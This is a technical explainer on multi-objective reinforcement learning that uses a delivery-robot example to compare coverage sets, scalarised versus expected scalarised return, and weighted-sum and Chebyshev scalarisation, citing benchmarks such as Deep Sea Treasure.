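A mixture policy picks one of several fixed policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Its value vector is the average of the fixed policies' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its value vector is $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from C to A. An owner who wants an average safety score of 7 can get it by using C on 70% of days.

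In White's example, an even mixture of the first two actions is worth (15, 15). It dominates the third action, as the alternating policy does, and the agent only has to remember which action it drew at the start.

When policies can be mixed, a CCS is enough to build a complete PCS. If a policy's value lies below a line between two neighbouring members of the CCS, some mixture on that line dominates it. No policy's value can lie above all such lines, because some weighted sum would then rank that policy above every member of the CCS, and the CCS contains a best policy for every weighted sum.

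The policies in a mixture have to be neighbours. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that chooses at random between the nearest and the farthest treasure gets average results on the straight line between them. This is a poor choice in the convex version, because the front lies above that line. In the original, concave version, the other treasures lie below the line, so two policies can be enough to cover the problem even though its deterministic front has ten points.

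If the user also values balance, the set can shrink further. Suppose the robot's owner always prefers a smaller gap between the two average scores when their sum stays the same. Every mixture of A and C has scores that add up to 10, so the even mixture beats the others. It also beats B on both objectives, so the owner needs only this one policy. Roijers and colleagues warn that this preference for balance is a strong assumption, and it makes sense only if units of the two objectives are comparable.

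### When a full Pareto coverage set is necessary

Roijers and colleagues were surprised to conclude that only one of the six kinds of problem requires a full Pareto coverage set, even though the Pareto front is the most common target in the field. In that kind of problem, the user wants several policies to choose from, the utility function may be non-linear, and the policies have to be deterministic. If the utility function is a weighted sum, or if policies may choose actions at random, a CCS is enough.

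The distinction affects how much computation training takes, because a CCS is usually much smaller and each of its members solves an ordinary single-objective problem. Deschamps and colleagues note that some papers use the two terms interchangeably while presenting algorithms that can find only a CCS. A user who cannot accept random choice might therefore believe that such an algorithm has returned every sensible compromise when policies like B are missing.

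The conclusion depends on judging a policy by its average results. For many safety problems, that is the wrong way to judge it.

### Average first or judge first: SER and ESR

A utility function can enter the calculation at two points. Under scalarised expected return (SER), we average the outcomes over episodes and then apply the utility function. Under expected scalarised return (ESR), we apply it to the outcome of each episode and then average the results:

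$$\text{SER:}\quad u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right)\right]$$

For a weighted sum the two are equal. For other functions they can rank policies in opposite orders. Let one episode be one working day of the robot, let its three policies earn the same totals every day, and let the utility be the smaller of the two scores:

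| Policy | Outcome of a day | Average outcome | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of A and C | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The mixture wins by 5 to 4 under SER but scores zero under ESR, because every day is a failure on one objective or the other.

Under the mixture, the robot drives through the corridors at full speed on half of the days, whether or not people are in the way, and stays in its bay on the other half. The average safety score looks respectable, but someone the robot hits on Monday isn't helped by its staying in its bay on Tuesday. An average over episodes hides irreversible harm within a single episode. The people affected need a policy that is acceptable on each day, and of the four, only B has a utility above zero.

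This also undermines the argument for the smaller set. Once the owner allows mixtures, the mixture worth (5, 5) dominates B, so B is not on the Pareto front. An algorithm that discards dominated value vectors would therefore discard B, the policy an owner should choose if they judge each day separately. Deschamps and colleagues make the same point about their delivery truck. If it draws one client at random for each episode, the deliveries are fair on average, but in every episode one client gets nothing and might end the contract.

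The alternating policy in White's example switches actions within an episode and earns (15.8, 14.2) every time, so its smaller total is 14.2 under both SER and ESR. The even mixture of the first two actions, by contrast, scores 15 under SER and zero under ESR. An agent can also choose at random at every step instead of once per episode, but Deschamps and colleagues cite a finding that calculating the probabilities that would produce a desired value vector is infeasible in practice.

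The right criterion depends on how the user will use the policy. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for a late arrival by coming early on other days, so the average matters and SER is appropriate. The other pays a fine for every late arrival and should use ESR, as should a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Felten and colleagues recommend ESR for critical applications such as cancer detection and SER for repetitive ones such as investment.

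ESR does not rule out rare disasters, because it still averages utilities over episodes. A policy that earns (10, 10) on 99 days out of 100 and (10, 0) on the other has an ESR of 9.9 and easily beats B. An owner who finds that one day intolerable has to give it a very low utility or impose a separate limit.

### What ESR demands of the agent

Under ESR, the best action often depends on the rewards the agent has already received in the episode. Vamplew and Foale (2026) show this with a two-step problem in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). The utility is again the smaller of the two objectives' totals.

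An agent that remembers its first reward can always pick the other kind and finish with (4, 4), for an ESR of 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the wrong kind in half the episodes, finishing with a utility of 0 in those and 4 in the others, for an ESR of 2. Choosing the last action at random does not raise its ESR, but it would help under SER because the totals then average (4, 4).

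Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose state includes past rewards must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Earlier work had overlooked this requirement. It is easy to meet in a video game but harder with robots, because engineers often measure a robot's rewards in training with equipment such as thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors, which may be missing or may fail in everyday use. If the delivery robot's safety score came from cameras in a training hall, the robot could not calculate its total for the day when working in an ordinary office.

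Engineers can train a model to predict the missing rewards, but they have to do it before they train the policy. In the two-step problem, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which the agent never received in training and which doesn't help it choose the last action. Suppose the agent also has a safer option at the start that always leads to a total of (3, 3). It should reject this option if it will see its rewards, since it can then score 4, but take it if it won't, since 3 is better than an average of 2. A policy that learned from the true rewards would therefore wrongly reject the safer option when deployed without them.

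Some problems do not have this difficulty. In a fully deterministic environment, or one that gives rewards only at the very end, the current state may already determine what the agent has earned.

### Coverage sets for ESR

When Hayes and colleagues wrote their guide, ESR had no established coverage set, and they listed this as an open problem. The set has to depend on the whole distribution of outcomes, because the average outcome is not enough to decide which policies to keep. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) proposed such a set, based on first-order stochastic dominance, an idea from economics. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes this as the first solution set for ESR in sequential problems.

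Rodriguez-Soto gives the basic test in its current form. Write $F^{\pi}(\mathbf{x})$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ ends an episode with every objective at or below the corresponding entry of $\mathbf{x}$. Policy $\pi$ stochastically dominates $\pi'$ if

$$F^{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) \le F^{\pi'}(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x}$$

The policies that survive this comparison form the distributional undominated set, which covers the Pareto front and can be larger.

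With several objectives, discarding policies by this test is safe only for some utility functions. Rodriguez-Soto writes that everyone whose utility strictly increases with each objective would prefer the dominating policy, but the robot provides a counterexample. The even mixture of A and C passes the test against a policy that earns (10, 10) on half of its days and (0, 0) on the rest, because the mixture never does badly on both objectives at once. But an owner whose utility is the smaller of the day's two scores gets 0 from the mixture and an average of 5 from the other policy. Adding a tiny bonus for the sum of the scores makes this utility strictly increasing and leaves the ranking unchanged. An owner who cares about the worse score of the day should therefore check that the test is safe for their utility function.

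Few algorithms aim at ESR in the first place. Felten and colleagues observe that most published methods optimise either a weighted sum or SER.

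## Adding objectives with fixed weights, and where it fails

The weighted sum gives every extra unit of an objective the same worth, no matter how much of that objective or any other the agent already has. This assumption makes the method easy to use but also causes most of its failures.

### Why the weighted sum is the default

Averages and sums are both linear, so for any list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, weighting the totals and weighting each step's rewards give the same result:

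$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right) \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary Markov decision process with the single reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. Grand-Clément (2026) derives this equality in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists the weighted sum as equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. A programmer only has to combine the rewards as they arrive and can leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0), which were a problem for the worst-score rule, are not a problem here. With equal weights each step earns 1.5, and the total of 3 equals the weighted sum of (3, 3).

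Adding objectives with fixed weights also guarantees that the highest-scoring policy is on the Pareto front if all the weights are above zero, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. With all the weight on the task, for example, policy A ties with a policy that takes the same short route but scrapes the walls, worth (10, −3), even though A dominates it.

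### Policies that no weights can reach

For the delivery robot, policy A is worth (10, 0), B is worth (4, 4) and C is worth (0, 10). No weights make B score higher than both A and C. B comes closest at equal weights, where it scores 4 and the others score 5. If B were improved to (5.1, 5.1), it would score highest, but only when the task weight is between 0.49 and 0.51.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained geometrically why weighted sums find points from all parts of a front only when the front is convex. On a chart with the task on one axis and safety on the other, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. To find the policy with the best score, we slide the line outwards until it is about to leave the last available point. That point is always where the front bulges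 outwards. B sits in a dent between A and C, so the line passes B before it has passed both A and C, whatever its slope.

The same thing happens in realistic planning problems. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024) planned routes for a robot past two obstacles, aiming to keep the route short and stay far from the nearest obstacle. The weighted sum found many routes that pass between the obstacles but only a few that go around them. No weights produce the missing routes, so a finer grid of weights would not have helped. Wilde and colleagues explain that a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, which makes the distance objective non-convex. Robots ordinarily face this situation, and the paper cites work that uses weighted sums for self-driving cars, robot arms, teams of robots and models of how people judge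 a robot's behaviour.

### Small changes in weight, large changes in behaviour

With weight $w$ on the task and $1-w$ on safety, the robot's best score is the larger of $10w$, from A, and $10(1-w)$, from C. Plotted against $w$, this score forms a V with its lowest point at $w = 0.5$. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in a finite problem the best weighted value is a convex function of the weights made up of straight pieces. The same policy stays optimal along each piece, so changing the weights has no effect on what the agent does until they reach the next piece, where the best policy changes abruptly.

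This makes tuning by hand risky. Suppose an engineer trains the robot with a task weight of 0.45 and it never leaves its bay. Raising the weight to 0.48 changes nothing. At 0.52 the robot drives through the corridors at full speed, and no weight in between would have made it slow down near people.

Errors in learning have the same effect near the switch. At a weight of 0.49, C scores 5.1 and A scores 4.9. If the agent overestimates A by just over 0.2, it picks A. This lowers the weighted score by only 0.2, but average safety drops from 10 to 0.

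Changing the weights causes smaller jumps when a problem has many policies along a convex front. In the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, raising the weight on treasure sends the submarine to a treasure a little farther out.

### Ties between very different policies

At equal weights, A and C tie, along with all their mixtures. An owner might want the robot to follow C on 70% of days. That mixture is optimal only at equal weights, where every other mixture of A and C is also optimal, so the owner cannot specify it by choosing weights.

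Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, make the same point with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Choosing randomly between them gives a straight-line front, where the weighted sum is either highest at one end or equal at every point. A learner could list all the tied policies, but Qiu and colleagues note that this is computationally difficult. A typical algorithm returns whichever one it finds. Q-learning settles on a single action in each state, so it usually returns a deterministic policy at one end, such as A or C.

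Ties also occur in convex Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark. The 7th, 8th and 9th treasures are worth 19.6, 20.3 and 22.4 and lie 13, 14 and 17 steps away. Their value rises by 0.7 per extra step, so the three points are on a straight line. Without discounting, the 8th treasure is optimal only when the weight on treasure is exactly 10/17, and there it ties with both neighbours. An algorithm that relies on weighted sums can easily miss it, although it is on the Pareto front.

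### Even weights, uneven coverage

To find several policies, practitioners often train once for each of a series of evenly spaced weights. In convex Deep Sea Treasure, without discounting, eleven such weights give these results:

| Weight on treasure | Best treasure |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1st (nearest) |
| 0.3 | 2nd |
| 0.4 | 3rd |
| 0.5 | 5th and 6th tie |
| 0.6 | 9th |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 10th (farthest) |

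Seven of the eleven runs end at the nearest or the farthest treasure. No run ends at the 4th, 7th or 8th, because the weights that favour the 4th to the 9th treasures all fall in the narrow range between 0.44 and 0.61. This front is convex, so concave regions did not cause the failure.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe the problem as one of speed. As the weight moves from 0 to 1, the best solution travels along the front, quickly in some places and slowly in others. If $\mathbf{V}(w)$ is the value vector of the best solution for weight $w$, the speed is

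$$v(w) = \left\lVert \frac{d}{dw}\mathbf{V}(w) \right\rVert, \qquad \Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\,dp}$$

and $\Phi(w)$ is the fraction of the front's length that the solution has covered by the time the weight reaches $w$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced solutions, we should use the weights $w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N)$ for $n = 0, \dots, N$.

For this to work, the solution has to move smoothly instead of jumping. Jiang and colleagues get smooth movement by adding a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Suppose the robot draws either A or C each morning and the reference is a fair coin toss. With a penalty of strength 1, it follows A with probability

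$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20w - 10)}}$$

This gives 50% at a weight of 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. The penalty has removed the jump and the tie, but at eight of the eleven evenly spaced weights the robot still follows one policy on at least 98% of days.

In most problems nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance. SURF therefore starts with even weights, trains for a while, measures the distances between neighbouring solutions, and shifts the weights towards the wide gaps before it trains again. Jiang and colleagues compared it with even weights under the same training budget. They measured the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so that 1 means perfectly even spacing:

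| Problem | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood (catching fish or gathering wood) | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car (finishing quickly or saving effort) | 74.96 | 3.75 |

Even weights did respectably on Fishwood, where both methods approximated the front equally well. The Mountain Car figure for even weights is unreliable because its standard deviation over eight runs was larger than its mean. In a further test, a small language model learned to summarise Reddit posts with separate rewards for quality and factual accuracy, and SURF cut the variation in spacing by more than half.

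Choosing better weights does not help with dents. For the robot's three deterministic policies, SURF would find nothing between A and C.

### Weights depend on units

As Roijers and colleagues define it, a weight is how much one unit of an objective adds to the score, so its meaning depends on the size of the unit. A weight of 0.7 on the task and 0.3 on safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the task matters more, though people tend to read it that way.

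Suppose an engineer starts recording the robot's safety in units one tenth as large. C is now worth (0, 100), although the robot behaves as before. With weights of 0.7 for the task and 0.3 for safety, the best policy changes from A, with a score of 7, to C, with a score of 30. The task weight at which A and C tie rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

The discount factor also changes the relative scale of the objectives. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, with a weight of 0.2 on treasure and 0.8 on time, the farthest treasure is the best choice without discounting, because its extra 123 units of treasure outweigh the 18 extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure of 124 shrinks to 18.6 because it arrives at the end, while the time penalties shrink much less because they are spread over every step. The nearest treasure is then the best choice under the same weights.

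Engineers can divide each objective by its typical size before weighting it. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) think that one earlier team scored much lower than another with a plain sum on the same robot tasks because it did not normalise rewards. Normalising makes the objectives comparable in size, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters to the people involved.

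### Every loss has a price

With weights of 0.7 for task reward and 0.3 for safety, a gain of about 0.43 units of task reward always makes up for the loss of one unit of safety. Suppose a new policy delivers many more parcels but injures people, so that its task reward is 24 and its safety value is −30. It scores 7.8 and beats A, which scores 7.

With a higher weight on safety, a policy needs more reward elsewhere to offset unsafe behavior, but there is still no limit on how unsafe it can be. At equal weights the reckless policy scores −3 and is rejected, but one with returns of (50, −30) would score 10 and be chosen. A fixed penalty for each violation of a safety rule has the same problem because it is also a term in a weighted sum, and an agent can offset it by earning enough reward elsewhere.

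A weighted sum also lets good days offset bad ones. Suppose a robot scores 9 on the task every day. Its safety score is 10 on 99 days out of 100 and −490 on the other, when it knocks someone down the stairs. Its average is (9, 5). The weighted sum ranks it above A, B and C for every task weight from 0.36 to 0.83. Switching from SER to ESR makes no difference to a weighted sum.

Users who care about balance therefore need something other than fixed weights. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) cites research on fairness between several users, which relies on non-linear functions such as Nash social welfare. This function multiplies the users' results together, so the score is zero if any user gets nothing.

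### The case for weighted sums: a convex polytope

The best theoretical argument for weighted sums concerns agents that may choose at random. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as one of two reasons for the method's appeal, alongside compatibility with standard algorithms. Grand-Clément proves a version of it under these conditions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.
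- All objectives share the same transition probabilities.
- The policy may be stochastic.
- The user judges a policy by its average total on each objective.

The value vectors of all available policies then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. With two objectives, it is normally a polygon. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Qiu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fixed-length episodes.

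The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value on any objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action. The possible frequencies form a polytope whose corners are the frequencies of deterministic stationary policies. The sum is linear in the frequencies, so the possible values also form a polytope.

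So memory cannot add new value vectors. In White's example with a discount factor of 0.9, the policy that alternates between two actions has the value vector (15.8, 14.2). A policy that takes the first action with probability 0.526 at every step gets the same returns on average.

Grand-Clément also proves that when the values form a polytope, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. For each corner of the front, we can choose weights that make it the only optimal value vector. Points between corners always tie with other points when they are optimal, but the user can reach them by mixing the corner policies.

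For the robot, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. B lies below the edge joining A and C, so some mixture of A and C has a better average than B on every objective. An owner who accepts mixtures and cares only about averages therefore loses nothing if maximizing the weighted sum never yields B.

### When the guarantee fails

If the owner requires a deterministic policy, the available values are three separate points instead of a triangle. Qiu and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy may then not be optimal for any weights, as is the case with B.

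The guarantee also doesn't help an owner who judges each day separately, as under ESR. The theorem still holds, but only for average values, and such an owner can prefer B to the mixture that dominates it on average.

Fixed weights can also cause problems when transition probabilities differ between objectives. Suppose the robot takes longer to stop on wet floors than on dry ones, and the owner treats good results on each as a separate objective. Grand-Clément shows that the set of values is still convex when policies may use memory, but may not be when they depend only on the current state. Finding the best policy for even two equally weighted conditions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

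A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so the set of values it can reach may have dents even if the set for all policies has none. Most research on this question comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

### What multi-task learning adds

The usual way to train a network on several tasks is to add up its errors, or losses, on all of them and reduce the total. Researchers have proposed many optimisers that adjust the balance between tasks during training, often by calculating a separate gradient (the direction in which the network's parameters should change) for each task. These methods are slower than using a weighted sum, but their inventors usually report better results.

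Kurin and colleagues compared several special optimisers with a plain, equally weighted sum on three image datasets and Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks for reinforcement learning. They added standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting to the plain sum, and no special optimiser consistently beat it. On the 50-task version of Meta-World, one training run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the optimisers. They suggest that the optimisers work partly by preventing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

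In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) traced the whole trade-off curve for models translating English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French training examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to changing the weights. Every multi-task optimiser ended up somewhere on the curve that these fixed weights had traced. In most runs, the weights that the optimisers set hardly changed during training.

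When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far less data, the trade-off disappeared on the test examples. Fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results in both languages, and no special optimiser found them. Xin and colleagues suggest that poor tuning could explain the gains in earlier papers, because it can make a weighted sum look much worse than it is. Testing only three widely spaced learning rates can change the results six to seven times as much as rerunning with a different random seed.

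Later work supports the idea that well-chosen fixed weights are good enough. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took weights that specialised optimisers had produced, kept them fixed, and got competitive results. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) avoid a computationally intensive search by choosing weights using measurements such as whether the tasks' gradients have similar sizes.

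*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) is less favourable to fixed weights. It studies simple linear networks with a shared layer too narrow to serve every task perfectly. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in the valley where they meet, which no choice of weights can reach. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on robot-arm data by training 100,000 models to predict three torques, with random weights on the three tasks. The results clustered around solutions that did well on only one or two of the torques, while two versions of a special optimiser found the balanced solutions that the weighted models missed. Choosing at random between two networks makes the front convex, as mixing does for policies.

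These findings are compatible. In Hu and colleagues' setting, once the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can perform as well as it can on all of them at once, so the tasks no longer conflict. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* suggests that large modern networks may avoid the conflict for a similar reason. Hu and colleagues accept the earlier experiments and say the field still needs a theory to explain them.

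This evidence only partly supports using fixed weights in reinforcement learning with conflicting objectives. Tasks such as translating into French and Chinese share a network's limited capacity, so a larger network can reduce the conflict between them. The delivery robot's objectives conflict because of the corridor and the people in it, so no network of any size would let it drive at full speed and keep its distance. The experiments are a good reason to try a well-tuned weighted sum before a complicated optimiser, but they don't show that a weighted sum can find a policy like B.

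### A direct comparison on two benchmarks

Shah and Jeewa tested how many solutions weighted sums find when the front is concave. They compared three methods on the original Deep Sea Treasure with a discount factor of 0.9. Two were versions of Q-learning that keep a separate Q-value for each objective and combine them to choose an action. One used a weighted sum, and the other used Chebyshev scalarisation, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Shah and Jeewa trained both with eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, learns many policies in a single run. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

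| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Reference front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures. It could not have found the others with any choice of weights, because they all lie below the line between those two, with or without discounting. In theory, the best choice switches from the nearest treasure to the farthest at a treasure weight of about 0.30, so four of the eleven weightings should lead to the nearest and seven to the farthest.

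Pareto Q-learning did even better than it appears from the table, because the one solution it missed is not on the discounted front. That solution is the treasure worth 24, which is 13 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, it scores 6.78 for treasure and −7.46 for time. The treasure worth 16, nine steps away, is better on both objectives, scoring 6.89 and −6.13. A complete discounted front therefore has nine points.

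The hypervolume column is misleading in a different way, because it doesn't show that the weighted sum missed every compromise. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the reference value with two solutions because the farthest treasure accounts for most of the region.

Shah and Jeewa also observed that both versions of Q-learning found other solutions during training and later lost them. They suspect that the scalarisation functions favour certain regions. A simpler explanation for the weighted sum is that no weights make the other treasures optimal, so an agent that keeps improving its weighted score will eventually abandon them. An engineer could keep these solutions by saving policies during training, but the agent is not guaranteed to find them all.

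The ranking changed in their second environment, Four-Room, where the agent collects three kinds of coloured shapes on its way to a goal. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions (14 against 11 in the paper's discussion, but 12 against 9 in its results table). They could not include Pareto Q-learning because its tables would have been too large.

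Shah and Jeewa think the weighted sum did better here because the front is probably not concave everywhere. Nobody knows the front's true shape, so we can't tell from this result how many good policies either method missed. The two methods found entirely different sets of solutions, and the weighted sum's solutions were mostly good at collecting red circles. For each method, at least 50 of the 64 weightings added no new solution, even by the higher counts.

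## Chebyshev and other non-linear ways of combining objectives

Chebyshev scalarisation can select policy B, the delivery robot's compromise with scores of (4, 4), which a weighted sum cannot select with any fixed weights. It measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, made up of the best available score on each objective, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

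### The largest shortfall from an ideal point

For an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$ and weights $\mathbf{w}$, the best policy is the one that minimises

$$g(\pi) = \max_i\ w_i\left(p_i - V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

The robot's ideal point is (10, 10), because A scores 10 on the task and C scores 10 on safety. With weights of 0.5 each:

| Policy | Task shortfall × 0.5 | Safety shortfall × 0.5 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
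| A (10, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B (4, 4) | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| C (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

B wins, and it keeps winning for any task weight between 0.375 and 0.625. A wins above that range and C below it.

On a chart, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, which cannot reach into a dent, while points with the same Chebyshev score lie on an L. As the score gets worse, the corner of the L moves from the ideal point towards the policies, and it touches B before the arms touch A or C. Qiu and colleagues prove that every policy on the Pareto front has the best Chebyshev score for some positive weights, whether or not policies may act at random.

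The method also distinguishes between policies that score equally under a weighted sum. If the robot can choose randomly between A and C each morning, the best mixture for a task weight of $w$ chooses A with probability $w$. An owner who wants C on 70% of days can therefore set the task weight to 0.3.

The result depends on the ideal point, which engineers often have to estimate. Suppose they wrongly believe that a task score of 20 is possible. At equal weights, A's largest weighted shortfall is still 5, but B's rises to 8, so A ranks first.

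### Dominated answers and the smooth version

Because only the largest weighted shortfall counts, a dominated policy can tie for best. For example, policy B dominates policy D, which is worth (3, 4). With weights of 0.4 on the task and 0.6 on safety, both policies score 3.6 because safety is the larger weighted shortfall for each.

Roijers and colleagues give a version with a small extra term that breaks such ties. They reverse the sign, so the highest score wins:

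$$\psi(\pi) = -\max_i\ w_i\left|p_i - V_i^{\pi}\right| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\left|p_i - V_i^{\pi}\right|$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, B scores −3.660 and D scores −3.664. The extra term is a weighted sum, so it has to stay small. At equal weights, B's weighted shortfalls add up to 6 and A's to 5, so A would beat B if $\epsilon$ were above 2.

Another version replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation known as log-sum-exp, again to be minimised:

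$$g_{\mu}(\pi) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\left(p_i - V_i^{\pi}\right)}{\mu}\right)$$

For $m$ objectives, the smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\mu \log m$. With equal weights and $\mu = 1$, B scores 3.69 and A and C score 5.01, so B still wins. With $\mu = 10$, B scores 9.93 and A and C score 9.74, so A and C win, because a heavily smoothed maximum behaves like a weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues prove that with positive weights and a small enough $\mu$, the smooth version can find every policy on the Pareto front and never returns a dominated one such as D.

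### Why the Bellman equation fails

As with the worst-score rule, the Chebyshev score of the total reward is not generally the sum of the scores at each step. Roijers and colleagues show this with the same rewards as before, (0, 3) and (3, 0). They use an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and no discounting. The total reward is (3, 3), which matches the ideal point and scores 0. Scored separately, each step gets −1.515, and the sum is −3.03.

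The agent can therefore no longer use the Bellman equation to find the action that leads to the best overall score. The Chebyshev version of Q-learning that Shah and Jeewa tested takes the action whose estimated future returns score best, which is not guaranteed to produce the best policy. This and the coarse grid of weights may explain why it found so few treasures.

The remedy depends on whether the user judges each episode separately (ESR) or judges the averages (SER).

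### Remedies when every episode counts

Under ESR, the agent can add the rewards it has received so far to its state, as in Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem. Each step's reward can then be the change in utility it causes, and these changes sum to the total change over the episode. But this increases the number of states. If each of two totals can take 100 values, every original state becomes 10,000 states.

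*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) handles large problems with a neural network that predicts the whole distribution of future returns. To choose an action, the agent adds its past rewards to each possible future return, applies the utility function to each total, and averages the results, weighted by probability. Suppose the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals and the agent has already earned (2, 2). One action adds (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, while another always adds (1, 1). The first action leads to (6, 2) or (2, 6), so its utility is always 2, even though its average total of (4, 4) is higher. The agent picks the second action because it always leads to (3, 3), which has a utility of 3.

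In tests on several MO-Gymnasium problems, the algorithm learned better policies than existing methods did, and it needed less experience. A second version trains policies for several utility functions at once and shares experience among them. The network stores each distribution as probabilities on a grid, which limits the number of objectives it can handle. With 50 grid points per objective, two objectives need 2,500 probabilities for every action and three need 125,000.

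The theory behind the algorithm is less convincing, because one of its stated results fails for the smaller-total rule. Chouaki and colleagues state that each update shrinks the difference between two predictions' expected utilities if $\gamma K < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $K$ limits how fast the utility can change. The smaller-total rule has $K = 1$, so it meets this condition for any discount factor below 1. But the predictions (0, 5) and (5, 0) for the same state both have a utility of 0. After a reward of (5, 0) with a discount factor of 0.9, they become (5, 4.5) and (9.5, 0), with utilities of 4.5 and 0, so the difference grows from 0 to 4.5.

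### Remedies when averages count

Under SER, an algorithm can optimise how often the agent takes each action in each state instead of choosing the actions directly. A policy's values are linear in these visit frequencies, so the Chebyshev problem becomes a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently:

$$\text{minimise } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i\Big(p_i - \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)\Big) \le z \ \text{ for every } i$$

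Here $x(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency of action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_i(s,a)$ is the expected reward on objective $i$. Further constraints ensure that the agent leaves each state only as often as it arrives there, allowing for discounting. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

In White's example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and a discount factor of 0.9, the frequencies add up to 10. For an ideal point of (30, 30) and equal weights, the program splits them evenly between the first two actions. This gives values of (15, 15) and a largest weighted shortfall of 7.5, compared with 10 for always taking the third action.

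For the robot, the same calculation picks the even mixture of A and C, because its largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, which is smaller than B's 3. Chebyshev scalarisation therefore picks B only if the owner rules out random choice or judges each day separately.

A linear program needs the transition probabilities. Qiu and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns them through experience. In each round, it:

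1. raises the internal weight on objectives with large weighted shortfalls;
2. updates one extra policy per objective to estimate the ideal point;
3. trains the main policy on a weighted sum with the current weights, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

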